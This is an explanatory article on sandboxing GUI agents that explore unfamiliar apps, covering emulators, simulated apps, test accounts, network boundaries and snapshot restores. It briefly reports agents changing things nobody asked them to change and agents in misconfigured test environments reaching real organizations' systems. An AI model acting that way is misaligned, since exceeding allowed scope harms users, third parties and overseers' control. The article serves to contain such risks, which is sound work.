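# Emulators, snapshots and test accounts for agents exploring unfamiliar apps

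## Why exploring an app has side effects, and where an app keeps its state

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates software through its screen by tapping, clicking and typing. It can explore an unfamiliar app before anyone gives it a task, trying the controls to learn what they do and recording what it learns for later use. Some of those controls send messages, change settings, delete data or spend money, and the agent may press one before it knows what it does. Developers therefore try to confine exploration to emulated phones, devices they can restore to an earlier state, and test accounts that belong to no real person. How well this works depends largely on where the app stores what the agent changes.

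Developers accept the risk because fixed instructions go out of date. In *Toward Autonomous UI Exploration*, Nica, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2025) give the example of an office bot that encounters a newly upgraded payroll dashboard. They separate an agent's knowledge of which functions exist from its skill at carrying out a task, since an agent may know that a button exists and still fail to click it. To measure exploration alone, they gave agents 2,000 actions in a private copy of GitLab, a website for managing software projects. When it could read the page's underlying structure, their best method found 77.2% as many functions as people found in an hour. When it could see only the screen, it found 59.0% as many.

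### What an exploring agent does

*UI-KOBE* (Chai, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explores mobile apps in a loop. The system takes a screenshot, and a language model describes the page and lists the elements an agent could use. The system then checks whether it has seen this screen before by comparing first the descriptions and then the screenshots. A planner proposes one untried interaction in plain words, and a second model turns the proposal into a single tap, swipe or text entry. The next screenshot shows the result.

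The record is a graph. Each node is a screen, defined by its function, so search results for milk and search results for bread count as the same node. Each edge is a transition the system has observed, stored with the action, the instruction behind it and the effect. If an action changes something but leaves the agent on the same screen, such as flipping a switch, the edge loops back to the same node, with a note of which visible value changed.

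Chai and colleagues allowed 300 steps of exploration per app. The average graph had 54 screens and 226 transitions and cost $6.20 to build. The paper gives the average build time as 3.2 hours in one place and 6.4 in another. The graphs helped a lot, at least for small models. On AndroidWorld, a standard set of phone tasks, access to the graph raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 58.6% to 70.7%. On A3, which uses live online apps, the same model's success rate rose from 26% to 61%.

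All 300 steps are actions on a running app, though, and some run more than once. UI-KOBE can replay transitions it already knows to get back to a screen it has not finished exploring. If one of those transitions changes something, replaying it presumably changes it again. The graph also records only what the screen showed, so it misses any effect that never appears there.

Chai and colleagues warn of unintended payments, messages, account changes and deletions. They advise developers to explore in a sandbox, avoid private accounts and sensitive screens where possible, ask the user before high-impact actions and keep logs. This is sound advice, but avoiding sensitive screens requires knowing in advance which screens are sensitive.

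### Why the effect of a control is often unknown until someone presses it

An agent has to guess what a control does from its label, icon and surroundings, which are often poor evidence. People interviewed for *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (2025) reported that agents struggled with elements that had no clear text label, and one noticed that accuracy fell as buttons got smaller. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) lists another failure of GUI agents, in which the right operation stays invisible until some other action reveals it. An explorer therefore has to press some controls to find others, so it cannot list them all and rule out the risky ones before it starts.

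*PrecogUI* (2026) argues that mainstream GUI agents react to what they see without foreseeing the effects of their actions, and it adds a component that forecasts the next screen layout before the agent acts. The paper reports that this forecast can misjudge confirmation dialogs, where the layout barely changes. This weakness matters because a confirmation dialog is often the last step before a purchase. Even a perfect layout forecast would miss effects that don't appear on the screen.

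Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024), in *From Interaction to Impact*, tested whether language models can judge how serious an action on a phone is. They built a classification of impacts with 12 experts, then tested models on about 1,500 recorded examples. Models did better when given the classification, but they remained unreliable on the subtler categories and tended to overrate impact. Current models may well do better. Better judgement would not fully solve the problem, because the same action can have different effects depending on circumstances that the screen does not show. The experts gave the example of logging in to a bank from a foreign country, which may set off extra security checks.

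Agents also tap the wrong element by mistake. In their error analysis, Chai and colleagues found cases where the agent tapped an element next to the one the planner had selected, and the system stored the result as though the intended control had caused it. The graph then contains an error, which can mislead anyone who later reads it to find out what the agent did to an account.

Some exploration methods include instructions that cause side effects. *Towards Comprehensive Mobile Application Testing for User-centric Feature Coverage* (2026) prints the prompt given to its explorer, which includes the rule "If you see a *NEW* text input, type and send." This is reasonable for a tester who wants to cover an app's features, but in an app with a chat window it means writing to whoever is at the other end. The prompt also forbids the agent from leaving the app for the phone's settings or the app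 store, and requires it to switch the language back to English before it finishes if it has changed it. The language rule is a small example of teardown, which means undoing an episode's effects through the app itself. An episode is one run of the agent from a starting state to a stop.

A more common precaution is to return to the previous screen after each action. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (2026) describes an explorer, run on controlled real devices, that tries to do this and records where it lands if it fails. The explorer in *Not All Graphs Are Maps* (Orsini, Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues, 2026) checks that it has returned before it tries the next action. It took 12,935 forward actions across six apps, including Amazon and Google Maps. But the check compares the appearance and layout of screens. If the agent sends a message and presses "back", it may well return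 to the screen it started from even though the message has been sent.

Orsini and colleagues also distinguish navigation, which is getting to the right page, from the final action that enters content, sends, buys, deletes or changes a sensitive setting. Their benchmark tests only navigation. If the task is to clear the last hour of browsing history, the agent succeeds when it reaches the dialog and does not have to tap "Clear data". They could mark these stopping points because they had recordings of people doing the tasks. An explorer on its first visit to an app has no marked stopping points. Their explorer chooses among untried controls by type (images first, then scrolling, swiping and cards), which does little to predict the consequences of using them.

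### Sandboxes, snapshots and test accounts

If nobody can reliably sort the controls beforehand, the agent can instead press them somewhere the effects matter less. A sandbox is any environment set apart for exploration, and there are several kinds.

An emulator, such as an Android Virtual Device, is software that imitates a phone and runs real app packages. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, with its own operating system, separated from the machine that hosts it. A cloud phone is an Android instance in a data centre that the agent operates remotely. In all three, the agent can use the real app, which normally connects to its real servers.

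A simulated app is a rebuilt imitation with no connection to the real service. *KnowU-Bench* (2026) contains two simulated food-delivery apps. Its developers took an existing open project, removed the parts that depended on a server, and left an ordering process that runs on fixed lists of shops, menus and addresses, so an agent's orders never reach a real restaurant. *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) has 28 simulated apps that run in a browser and touch no real account or money.

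A snapshot is a saved copy of a device's state at one moment, and restoring the device returns it to that state. A test account is one that somebody creates for exploration. No real user relies on it, and its owner can throw it away. A developer needs to think about the account separately from the device. If someone signs in to an emulator with a personal account, the emulator keeps the agent off their phone, but the agent can still reach their real order history.

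### The four places where state lives

A hypothetical grocery-delivery app keeps its display settings, such as text size and dark mode, on the phone. It keeps the basket on the company's servers, so a customer who fills it on the phone can also see it on a laptop. The app can sync contacts with the customer's online address book so that friends can share an order, and the customer's account has a saved payment card.

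The display settings are local state, which is data held on the device. *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (Lee, Jin and Lee, 2026) lists where Android apps store this data: databases, files in internal or external storage, and small configuration files called SharedPreferences. A full snapshot can capture all of these.

The basket is server-side state, which the app's operator holds. The phone shows a copy, and after a restore the app will eventually fetch the current version from the server. This is a constant problem for researchers who need stable experiments. Lee and colleagues left the Instagram and Walmart tasks out of one of their benchmarks because remote servers control those apps. Wu and colleagues describe the state of everyday apps as "split across proprietary storage, caches, and remote services", which makes it hard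 to set up a chosen starting point or return to it.

People who run an app's server themselves can also save its state, but someone exploring another company's grocery app cannot save that company's database. *MobileWorld* (2025), a benchmark built partly on open-source apps, hosted the backends (the server programs behind the apps) and saved a copy of one platform's complete backend, including its database and stored media. This copy is separate from a snapshot of the device. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), which tests agents on the same benchmark, has to tell them that data may be on the device, in a backend that runs in a container, or in a backend across the network.

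State can also be stored in a linked service, an outside service connected to the app or the account, such as cloud storage, email, a calendar or contact sync. In the example, this is the online address book. A different company may run it. It keeps its own copy of the data it receives and may send that copy to the customer's other devices.

Finally, state may be with other people, such as a friend who has read an invitation or a warehouse picker who has taken a bag of onions off the shelf. Zhang and colleagues added a category for effects on other users after participants in their workshops pointed out that a person cannot "unsee" what an agent has shared with them. Participants also noted that undoing an action may leave notifications or confirmation emails behind.

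A device snapshot, however good, covers only local state, because the other three places on this list are not on the device.

Now suppose an agent starts to explore the grocery app. Within its first few dozen steps it might try to:

1. switch the display to dark mode;
2. add a carton of milk to the basket;
3. turn on contact sync;
4. send a friend an invitation to share the order;
5. place the order with the saved card.

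A planner like the one in UI-KOBE would choose among these using the page description, the transitions already in the graph and the list of elements it has not tried. "Place order" would look promising to such a planner because it probably leads to a screen the agent has never seen. A single press may also write to several places. The order changes the operator's records, may send a receipt to an email account, and sets a shop worker and a driver to work.

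### Three separate aims

Containment means keeping the effects of exploration where the developer wants them. It has three aims, and a setup can meet some of them but not others.

One reason to limit side effects is to protect the user, whose data, settings, reputation and money an agent could damage. Another is to protect third parties, such as the friend who gets an invitation or the shop that packs an order nobody wants. They never agreed to take part, and a test account does little to protect them because they still receive the messages it sends.

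The remaining aim is to give the agent repeatable starting conditions. This can look like a matter of laboratory tidiness, but learning depends on it. Wu and colleagues point out that some training methods run the same task several times from an identical starting state and compare the attempts. If the basket already holds milk from the last attempt, the comparison is partly about the milk. The record of an exploration suffers too, because a checkout button that works with a full basket may do nothing with an empty one. (Agents also change things that no one asked them to change, at rates Wu and colleagues were able to measure, so the leftovers are not always the ones a developer would look for.)

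Orsini and colleagues protected real users well, but they report that their runs did not all start from the same state. They used dedicated test devices and disposable accounts, with no real user's data, and started each app on a freshly reset emulator. However, login state and private account data carried over from one task to the next within the same app. In one later set of runs, some episodes also began from whatever the previous task had left behind, such as the last tab open in the Clock app or a sub-page of Settings.

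The grocery app can also affect other people, even when the emulator returns to the same snapshot before every episode and is signed in to a test account with no card attached. Suppose the address book in that snapshot contains one real telephone number. If the agent tries the invitation button in each of forty episodes, the owner of that number may get forty invitations.

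## Choosing where the agent explores

Cutting the emulator's connection to the delivery company would have prevented the forty invitations, but it would also have disabled most of the app. Developers face this tradeoff whenever they choose an environment. A simulated app has no link to any real service, but few apps exist in simulated form. A physical phone runs almost every app and is the hardest environment to restore to its original state.

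### Simulated apps

An agent can press anything in a simulated app, and the developer can easily undo the result. Wu and colleagues store MobileGym's entire state as structured text, so they can reset it in milliseconds by loading an earlier version.

Simulated apps also take few computing resources to run. Wu and colleagues compared MobileGym with AndroidWorld, MobileWorld and AndroidLab, another set of phone tasks that runs on an emulator. Cold-start time is how long a copy takes to start from nothing.

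| Environment | Memory per copy | Disk | Cold start | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileGym (simulated) | about 400 MB | about 50 MB | about 3 seconds | Wu and colleagues measured them |
| AndroidWorld (emulator) | about 4.5 GB | about 20 GB | about 78 seconds | Wu and colleagues measured them |
| AndroidLab (emulator) | about 6 GB | about 9 GB | not given | AndroidLab's code repository |
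| MobileWorld (emulator) | at least 4.5 GB | at least 20 GB | not given | lower bounds, inferred because MobileWorld builds on AndroidWorld |

The gap in memory is large, and other measurements support it. A single server ran 256 copies of MobileGym at once in about 100 GB. The other two columns are harder to compare. Wu and colleagues timed AndroidWorld without KVM, a Linux feature that speeds up emulators, and note that AndroidWorld usually starts faster with it. The 50 MB of disk space covers only MobileGym's code, and the full installation takes about 1.5 GB with pictures and other content. Several emulators can share one system image and add about 1 GB each.

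The drawback of simulated apps is that they cover less than the real ones. MobileGym has 12 everyday apps and 16 system apps, and each everyday app reproduces the main uses of the original without its less common features. It also leaves out fraud checks and policy changes on the operator's servers. These gaps are an especially serious limit for exploration, because somebody has to explore an app before imitating it, and the agent can then find only what that person included. An agent can learn from a simulated shop how checkouts tend to work, but not where one company moved its refund button last week.

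Another way to widen coverage is to have a language model generate the app's responses as the agent acts. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a report from Alibaba's MAI Team, describes using this method for rare situations that nobody has programmed. Its agent works mainly through structured commands, with few taps on a screen. The report warns that the generated responses may contradict the agent's earlier actions, so the team has to validate the records before using them. The problem looks worse for an agent exploring an unfamiliar app, since it might record a button that the model invented.

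### Emulators and virtual machines

On an emulator, the agent sees the app's real menus and the app connects to its real servers, but the agent can't reach the user's own phone or files. The developer can usually reset the emulator from a snapshot. A virtual machine does the same for desktop software, but shared folders and a shared clipboard can link it to the host computer, so a developer should turn both off.

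Emulators need far more hardware than simulated apps, but they can still run in large numbers. *MAI-UI Technical Report* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs up to 512 emulators at once on ten cloud servers. Wu and colleagues put the total memory of those servers at 3,840 GB, which comes to 7.5 GB per emulator. A central program resets each emulator after an attempt, assigns it to the next attempt, and replaces any emulator that fails. The larger scale seems to have been worthwhile, since moving from 32 to 512 parallel environments raised the trained agent's success rate by 5.2 percentage points.

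Zhou and colleagues chose virtual devices over physical ones because every training attempt needs its own isolated copy of the phone. This was practical because they used more than 35 system and open-source apps, including a workplace chat app, a social network and a shop, and hosted the necessary servers themselves, so no outside company had to accept their emulators. However, this also meant that the agent never used an outside company's app.

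### Cloud phones

Zhou and colleagues ran those 512 emulators themselves in a data centre. A cloud phone is an Android instance that a provider owns, maintains and rents to the developer. This keeps the agent away from the developer's own computers and office network, but it protects the app's servers and other people no better than an emulator does. The provider may also be able to see whatever the agent types, including the test account's password.

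Cloud phone providers generally offer some way to wipe or replace an instance, but a developer should check whether this can restore a chosen state or only gives a fresh start. Developers pay rent on the phones, which suits a week of exploration better than months of continuous training. Some cloud phones are virtual Android instances and others are real handsets in a rack, and this affects which apps will run. An app that checks for genuine hardware may run on a real handset but not on a virtual instance.

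### Dedicated physical phones

Cao, Duan and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for real phones in *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report*. They maintain hundreds of phones and dozens of tablets from nearly ten brands, and the phones cover the 100 commercial apps with the most traffic. They argue that captchas, expired logins, payment checks and risk control (an operator's automated checks for suspicious use) affect what an agent encounters in practice, and that emulators rarely reproduce them. If so, an agent that explores only in emulators may never see some of the screens that would stop it on a user's phone.

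A dedicated phone protects the user's own phone but little else, because the app, the network and the service are all real. It also takes a lot of staff work. Staff must install the apps, sign in to accounts and deal with permission prompts before a phone joins the pool. The phone may then go offline, lose its login or trigger risk control at any time. Cao and colleagues therefore have idle phones request work when they are ready, and maintenance staff repair the rest by hand through a browser. They do not report prices.

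Wu and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with a single phone. They wanted to repeat 67 of their simulated tasks on it but had to drop eight. Three would have changed an account irreversibly, one would have used up something they couldn't get back, and four needed a starting state, such as a history of past meetings, that they couldn't recreate. They tried only 15 of another 189 tasks, which the agent nearly always failed in simulation, because running them one at a time and restoring the phone by hand would have taken too much work.

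If an agent's behaviour leads an app's developer to flag a phone, a factory reset may not remove the flag. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* describes a feature called device recall, which lets a developer store up to three yes-or-no values about a device on Google's servers and read them after a reinstall or a reset. A developer could use one to record that a phone has already redeemed a free trial.

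### Why many commercial apps will not run on an emulator

Cao and colleagues report that mainstream commercial apps commonly detect emulators and that many run unreliably or not at all on virtual devices, but they give no count. Some mainstream apps do work on emulators, since Orsini and colleagues explored Amazon and Google Maps on them.

Operators have good reason to check for emulators, which are easy to copy and wipe and therefore useful to people who want many free trials or fake accounts. An agent exploring from a new test account may look much like one of these people to the operator.

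On Android, app developers can ask Google about a device through the Play Integrity API. Elliott and Lynch (2025), in *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration*, name Uber, TikTok, Stripe and Paytm among the companies that use it. They report that apps using its features see 80% less unauthorized use on average than other apps, but this is Google's figure for its own product and they don't explain the comparison.

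The check begins when the app requests a verdict at a moment its developers have chosen, such as launch, sign-in or a money transfer. Google assesses the app, the device and the account, and returns the result. The app's own server then uses the result to determine how to treat the user.

Google's *Integrity verdicts* lists what the result contains. By default it covers:

- whether the app is the version that Google Play distributes, without modifications;
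- whether the device is a genuine, certified Android device;
- whether the account signed in on the device got the app from Google Play.

A certified phone receives the label "MEETS_DEVICE_INTEGRITY", while the field is empty for an ordinary emulator. The field is also empty for a phone that has been rooted (given unrestricted access to the operating system) or shows signs of an attack, so it does not by itself distinguish a researcher's emulator from a compromised phone. When Google does not trust the device enough, it may also skip evaluating the app and the account.

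Google has a separate label for emulators that pass its checks, but currently limits it to Google Play Games on PC, its own product for playing Android games on a computer. The requirements for phones became stricter in May 2025. According to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*, every label for a device running Android 13 or later has since depended on evidence from the device's hardware.

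Google leaves blocking to developers and advises them to use a range of responses: allow the request, allow it with limits, ask for a captcha first, or deny it. An app may therefore open normally on an emulator and let the agent browse, then turn it away at sign-in or checkout. The agent's map of the app will then be wrong for a user with a normal phone, and the app may not show why. Google also advises developers to collect verdicts for a while before acting on them. Because the decision is made on the server, an app that works on an emulator this month may stop working next month without an update.

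Physical phones can fail these checks too. A developer who roots a phone to make it easier to reset may get the same empty field as an emulator. App developers can also check whether other software on the phone could capture the screen or control the device, which may well be true of a GUI agent installed as an app. They can also see how often their app has requested a verdict on that phone in the past hour. An agent that runs all day might reach the highest level, which is more than 50 for standard requests, while a person using the app normally rarely would.

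Play Integrity needs Google's Play Store and Play services on the device. Most of the apps Cao and colleagues list are Chinese, so the researchers probably encountered different checks with the same purpose.

When an app blocks emulators, its operator has decided which devices people may use for the service. The developer can then explore on an unmodified phone if the operator's terms allow automated use, ask the operator for access to a test system, or leave the app alone.

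### Deciding which device gets which task

Cao and colleagues use sandboxes for apps that remain stable under virtualization, and physical phones for apps that depend heavily on real devices, real networks and the state of the installed app. The sandboxes also run some commercial apps with fairly mild account risk control, and experiments in which every attempt must begin from the same page and account state. Although the project puts real phones first, its last stage of training combined hundreds of emulators with a group of phones.

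Alibaba's *Qwen-Planner-Agent* chooses an environment for each task instead of each app. It sends tasks with clear, repeatable effects to a programmed sandbox. It reserves real devices for tasks whose outcome depends on how a live phone or service behaves, because those devices cost more and are hard to reset or run in parallel. Routing by task suits exploration better than routing by app, since the same app can contain both a dark-mode switch and an order button.

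Both rules serve the quality of the training data, and neither asks what an action could do to somebody. This matters most for Xiaomi's rule. The apps with the strictest account and payment checks are often the ones where a mistake costs most, and a developer who follows the rule on its own will send exactly those apps to the devices that are hardest to reset. A procedure meant for containment has to look at consequences before compatibility:

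1. Go through the app by hand and list its functions. Mark any that could spend money, reach another person or make a permanent change.
2. Send the marked functions to a simulated app, or to an open-source app on a self-hosted server, if one resembles the real thing closely enough. Otherwise, keep the agent from making the final press.
3. Try the real app on an emulator with a test account. Check launch, sign-in and the main screens on several different days. If they stay stable, explore the unmarked functions there.
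4. If the app refuses the emulator or limits what it can do, use a dedicated and unmodified phone, provided the operator's terms allow it. Keep a person available to stop the run.
5. If no device is suitable, leave the function unexplored and have the agent ask the user when a task calls for it.

The list from step 1 will have gaps, because a person also has to guess what some controls do. The test account should therefore have no way to pay, and the device should have no real contacts, even when every function on the agent's route looks harmless.

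For the grocery-delivery app, the developer marks contact sync, the invitation and the order. The remaining tasks, dark mode and the basket, can go to an emulator if the app accepts one. Suppose the app shows the products on an emulator but asks for a captcha at sign-in and then denies access. Dark mode can stay on the emulator if the setting is available without an account. The basket needs an account, so it moves to a phone. Cao and colleagues test a similar task on physical phones, where the agent searches the Chinese grocery app Hema for self-heating rice and puts the cheapest one in the cart.

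The agent can practise ordering in the simulated food-delivery apps from KnowU-Bench, or in a self-hosted shop like the one that Zhou and colleagues use. This teaches it what order forms usually ask for, but not how this company's form is arranged. To see the real form, it can use the app on the phone and stop at the final confirmation page, as Cao and colleagues have their agent do with payments. Contact sync and invitations have no obvious substitute. The developer could try them with an address book whose entries all belong to the development team, or leave them out.

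### Setting the network boundary

The developer also has to decide what the device can connect to, whichever device is used. The strictest setting is offline, where simulated apps, clocks, file managers and notes stored on the phone still work. An app that relies on an account will mostly stop at its first screen, though the grocery app might show a few saved products and let the agent switch to dark mode. Integrity checks also need a connection, and Elliott and Lynch list network problems among the errors that app developers have to handle, so an app that requires a verdict at launch may not open offline even on a genuine phone.

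Taking the device offline can also delay an action instead of preventing it. Many email and messaging apps keep unsent messages and send them when the connection returns. The developer has to restore or wipe the device before reconnecting it, or the agent's messages may go out after the episode has ended.

An allowlist permits connections to named addresses and blocks all others. It works well with self-hosted apps, which may need only one server on the list. A commercial app may need its operator's servers, a separate host for pictures, a map provider, a sign-in service and Google, and any of these addresses can change without notice. If the list omits one, the app may show a blank picture or load forever, and the agent may record this as normal behavior. On a physical phone, the developer must also turn off mobile data, because a filter on the office Wi-Fi doesn't block connections made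 through the SIM card.

An allowlist can keep an agent off other sites, but it can't separate the harmless requests to a server from the ones that spend money. In a grocery app, the basket won't work unless the grocery company's server is on the list, and "Place order" probably sends its request to the same server. Blocking the payment company's address may not prevent the purchase either, since the grocery company can charge a saved card from its own systems.

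With open internet access, every app that accepts the device will work, and so will its advertisements and the links that open in a browser. This may be the only practical choice for commercial apps with many outside connections. The developer then relies on the test account, and on stopping the agent before the final press, to limit the damage. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that agents in misconfigured test environments had reached real organizations' systems. Before the first episode, a developer should test the boundary from the agent's device by trying to open an outside address that the settings are meant to block, and then trying to reach another computer on the office network.

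## Saving and restoring a device with snapshots

A network boundary limits where an agent's actions can reach, but the agent still changes the device it is using. It grants permissions, edits settings and deletes notes, and the next episode starts with those changes in place. On an emulator or a virtual machine, the developer can undo them by loading an earlier snapshot, but only for the parts of the device that the snapshot contains.

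### What a full-device snapshot contains

*Snapshots*, the Android Developers guide to the feature in Google's Android emulator, describes a snapshot as an image of the device's entire state, including system settings, app state and user data. The image covers memory as well as storage, so a half-written note that is on the screen when the developer saves the snapshot will be there after every restore.

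The guide compares loading a snapshot to waking a phone from sleep. A cold boot is more like switching on a phone that was off. It clears the memory but not the storage, so it does not restore a note that the agent deleted.

Cuttlefish, another virtual Android device, has supported snapshots since Android 15. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Cuttlefish* guide, the device first suspends, which stops its virtual processors and other virtual hardware and moves any buffered data into the virtual machine. Cuttlefish then saves the state of the processors, memory and other virtual hardware to a folder on disk. Because everything has stopped, all the saved parts describe the same moment. To restore the device, the developer stops it and launches it again from that folder.

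Desktop virtual machines work in much the same way. When someone takes a snapshot, the software commonly freezes the virtual disk and writes later changes to a separate file. It can then restore the machine by discarding that file and reloading the saved memory. OSWorld, a set of 369 desktop tasks for testing agents, runs in virtual machines that can return to a snapshot between tasks. Scripts then prepare the files for the next task.

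A snapshot doesn't include folders that the virtual machine shares with its host, so if the agent deletes a file in one, restoring the machine doesn't bring it back. On Cuttlefish, the developer has to switch off VirtioFS, a system for sharing files with the host, before taking a snapshot.

Cuttlefish can take snapshots only with SwiftShader, which draws the screen in software. According to Android Developers, however, the Android Emulator's snapshots are unreliable with software rendering, and the recommended setting is hardware or automatic. A developer who moves from one product to the other therefore has to change the graphics setting too.

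### Copying back only the app's data

Full snapshots take up a lot of space, partly because they include the contents of memory. *MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a lighter method to test agents on desktop apps such as Visual Studio Code. Each app runs in a container, which packages it with the software it needs. Before a new run, the system copies back the files that hold the user's data and then launches the app. It saves neither the whole operating system nor the app's memory. Yan and colleagues argue that full snapshots use too many resources and load too slowly for a benchmark that resets often.

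*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) also resets selected parts of the phone. Each of its 116 tasks has its own code for setting up the starting state and cleaning up afterwards. Before every task, the system sets the phone's clock to the same minute on 15 October 2023. AndroidWorld uses only apps that need no login and can store their data on the device.

Those choices avoid many of the difficulties a commercial app would cause. For example, a phone with its clock set to 2023 would probably reject the security certificates of today's servers.

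The two methods differ most in what they do about changes outside the app's own files. On a phone, some typical changes would turn out as follows:

| Change during an episode | Copying back the app's data files | Loading a full-device snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Dark mode in the app's own settings | Reverses it | Reverses it |
| Permission to read the phone's contacts | Leaves it | Reverses it |
| Picture saved to the phone's shared gallery | Leaves it | Reverses it |
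| Order of the recently used apps | Leaves it | Reverses it |
| Milk in a basket on the company's servers | Leaves it | Leaves it |

The middle column applies only if the developer copies the files correctly. The app should not be running during copying, or it may overwrite them. Lee and colleagues' system edits Android apps' stored data directly, and they instruct it to restore each file's owner and access settings and to allow for the extra files that accompany some databases. Records may also depend on each other. In one of their apps, deleting a post can also require deleting its comments and likes and correcting the totals. A developer who copies back only some of these records may create a state that the app would never produce, and the agent may then record the resulting errors as normal behaviour.

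Copying an Android app's private files usually requires root access too, which can make a device fail an app's integrity checks.

For exploration, a full snapshot is the safer default, because nobody knows where an unfamiliar app will write data. Restoring only the app's data makes more sense later, when the agent practises a familiar task many times. The developer can still restore the whole device occasionally, in case changes have built up outside the app.

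### A procedure for restoring between episodes

The following steps assume an emulator and a test account.

1. Choose a version of the emulator, the system image and the app, and turn off automatic updates. Install the app.
2. Grant the permissions that exploration needs and refuse the rest.
3. Sign in with the test account.
4. Dismiss the welcome tour, notices and other first-run screens.
5. Go to the screen where every episode should begin and wait until it finishes loading. Save a snapshot under a clear name, and keep a screenshot on the host computer.
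6. Test the restore. Create a note called "restore test", load the snapshot, and check that the note has gone.
7. Let the agent explore for one episode.
8. Copy the agent's notes, screenshots and logs to the host computer.
9. Load the snapshot again.
10. Compare the screen with the saved screenshot, then check a setting that the screen doesn't show. If either is wrong, stop and find out why before the next episode.

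Another snapshot is worth saving before step 2, because a new user will see the permission requests and the welcome tour, and an agent that always starts after them won't learn how they work. Each virtual device can have any number of named snapshots.

The snapshot from step 5 contains a working login, so the developer should guard the file as carefully as the account's password. The login may no longer work when the developer restores the snapshot later, because the operator keeps its own record of who is signed in.

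Step 8 matters most when the agent runs as an app on the phone, because its notes are then part of the local state and loading the snapshot erases them. Agents that run on the host don't have this problem.

In *MemGUI-Bench*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built the same separation into a test of agents' memory. By default, their system gives an agent up to three attempts at a task. After a failed attempt, the system resets the emulator from a snapshot, but the agent keeps its memory. They report that explicit long-term memory improved learning across attempts by 21.9 percentage points.

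Restoring a snapshot can make some of what an agent has recorded about an app out of date. "The search button is at the top right" is still true after a restore, but "the list has four notes" may not be. An agent should therefore record facts about the app's controls separately from facts about its current contents.

### What 200 restores cost

Wu and colleagues measured a cold start of about 78 seconds for AndroidWorld. At that speed, starting a fresh emulator for each of 200 episodes would take about 4.3 hours.

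According to Android Developers, an emulator can start up to ten times faster from a Quick Boot snapshot, which it normally loads at start-up, than from a cold boot. If it were ten times faster, each start would take 7.8 seconds and all 200 would take about 26 minutes.

This calculation combines figures from different setups, and nobody measured both on the same machine. Wu and colleagues timed their emulator without the Linux feature that usually speeds it up, and the tenfold gain is Google's stated best case. Loading a snapshot also needs a lot of memory, and it can be much slower if the computer runs short and starts using the hard disk instead. A developer who restores dozens of emulators at once is more likely to have this problem.

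Setting up an app after the device starts can take as long as starting the device. If signing in and dismissing the welcome tour takes a minute, doing it before each of 200 episodes adds 3.3 hours. Saving a snapshot after those steps and restoring it before each episode avoids most of that time.

Start time matters little when episodes are long. The 300-step explorations that Chai and colleagues ran took at least 3.2 hours on average, so a 78-second start would add less than 1% to the average running time.

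### One base snapshot for many apps

Lee and colleagues used a single base snapshot to test code on many apps. Their system, DroidTool, has a language model write small Python programs, called tools, that give a GUI agent shortcuts. One tool might add a note directly to a notes app's database, so the agent doesn't have to open the editor and type. A faulty tool could damage the database, so the system tests each one on an emulator before an agent can use it.

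The base snapshot has all the apps installed and an image file ready for use. The system tests the tools in groups, where each group works on one store of data, such as an app's notes. For each group, it:

1. boots the emulator afresh from the base snapshot;
2. turns on root access;
3. launches the app once so that it creates its files;
4. deals with permissions and first-run screens;
5. runs the tests.

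The next group gets its own fresh boot, so a tool that ruins one app's data can't affect the tests that follow.

This differs from the procedure above, which saves the snapshot after the permissions and first-run screens. Lee and colleagues have to repeat that setup after every boot, but they need only one snapshot for all their apps and have only one to rebuild after an update. Saving after setup is usually better for someone who explores a single app for 200 episodes.

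DroidTool doesn't restore the device between the tests in a group, so each test can use the data left by earlier ones. A tool for deleting notes, for example, needs a note to delete. A typical sequence reads the existing records, creates one, reads it back, changes it, deletes it and checks that it has gone. Of 121 proposed tools, 113 passed when the system tested them in such sequences, while 82 passed when it tested each tool separately on an emulator. When agents later used the tools, 90.2% of calls to those tested in sequences ran without an error, compared with 78.8% for those tested separately.

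Exploration episodes also have to be long enough for the agent to create something and then act on it. An agent that starts from an empty notes app and restores the snapshot after every tap will never learn what "Delete" does, because it never has anything to delete.

Even on a disposable emulator, the tests may change only records they created themselves and device settings. They may switch off Wi-Fi, for example, but must read the original setting first and restore it at the end. This teardown keeps later tests in the sequence usable, and the fresh boot protects the next group if the teardown fails.

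Across three sets of phone tasks, agents with the tools succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 74.7% for agents that used only the screen. They also took 6.5 steps on average instead of 8.1. Lee and colleagues also had an agent explore each app through its screen and write a guide for later use. Agents with these guides succeeded 71.4% of the time, slightly less often than agents without them. The graphs that Chai and colleagues built did help, but the largest reported gains were for a much smaller model.

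During exploration, the agent put a unique label in the name of anything it created, so it could tell its own records from existing ones. A developer can use such labels to check a restore. If a search after the restore finds the label from the last episode, the restore has failed.

### How restores go wrong on the device

According to Android Developers, any change to the emulator, the system image or the virtual device's settings invalidates that device's snapshots, and the next start has to be a cold boot. The device may then start with the last episode's changes still in storage, and a script that checks only whether it is on will continue with the task. Developers should avoid updates in the middle of a project and keep a script or written instructions for rebuilding the snapshot.

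The emulator's default settings can cause a similar mistake. When someone closes the emulator, it saves the current state as its Quick Boot snapshot, and it loads that snapshot at the next start. This lets a programmer continue yesterday's work conveniently, but during exploration it brings back whatever the agent left. The developer should turn off automatic saving and load the clean snapshot by name.

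Cuttlefish's option to force a save deletes any existing folder at the chosen location. A script that saves to the same location twice can therefore replace the clean snapshot with one taken after the device has been used.

Resetting only part of the device lets other state carry over from one episode to the next. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ColorAgent*, found this when they ran AndroidWorld repeatedly on the same virtual phone. For instance, the camera might still be in video mode from an earlier task. They now reset each of six apps before any task that uses it: Audio Recorder, Camera, Tasks, Markor, Simple Calendar Pro and Chrome. This takes little work, but somebody has to notice which apps cause trouble, and it doesn't reset anything outside those apps.

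Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidFlux*, show how much leftover state can matter. They wanted to put different agents into the same situation just after a mistake and see which could recover. They took 80 recordings of agents going wrong on AndroidWorld tasks and replayed the actions on an emulator, up to and including the mistake. The same actions reproduced the situation in 65 cases but not in the other 15.

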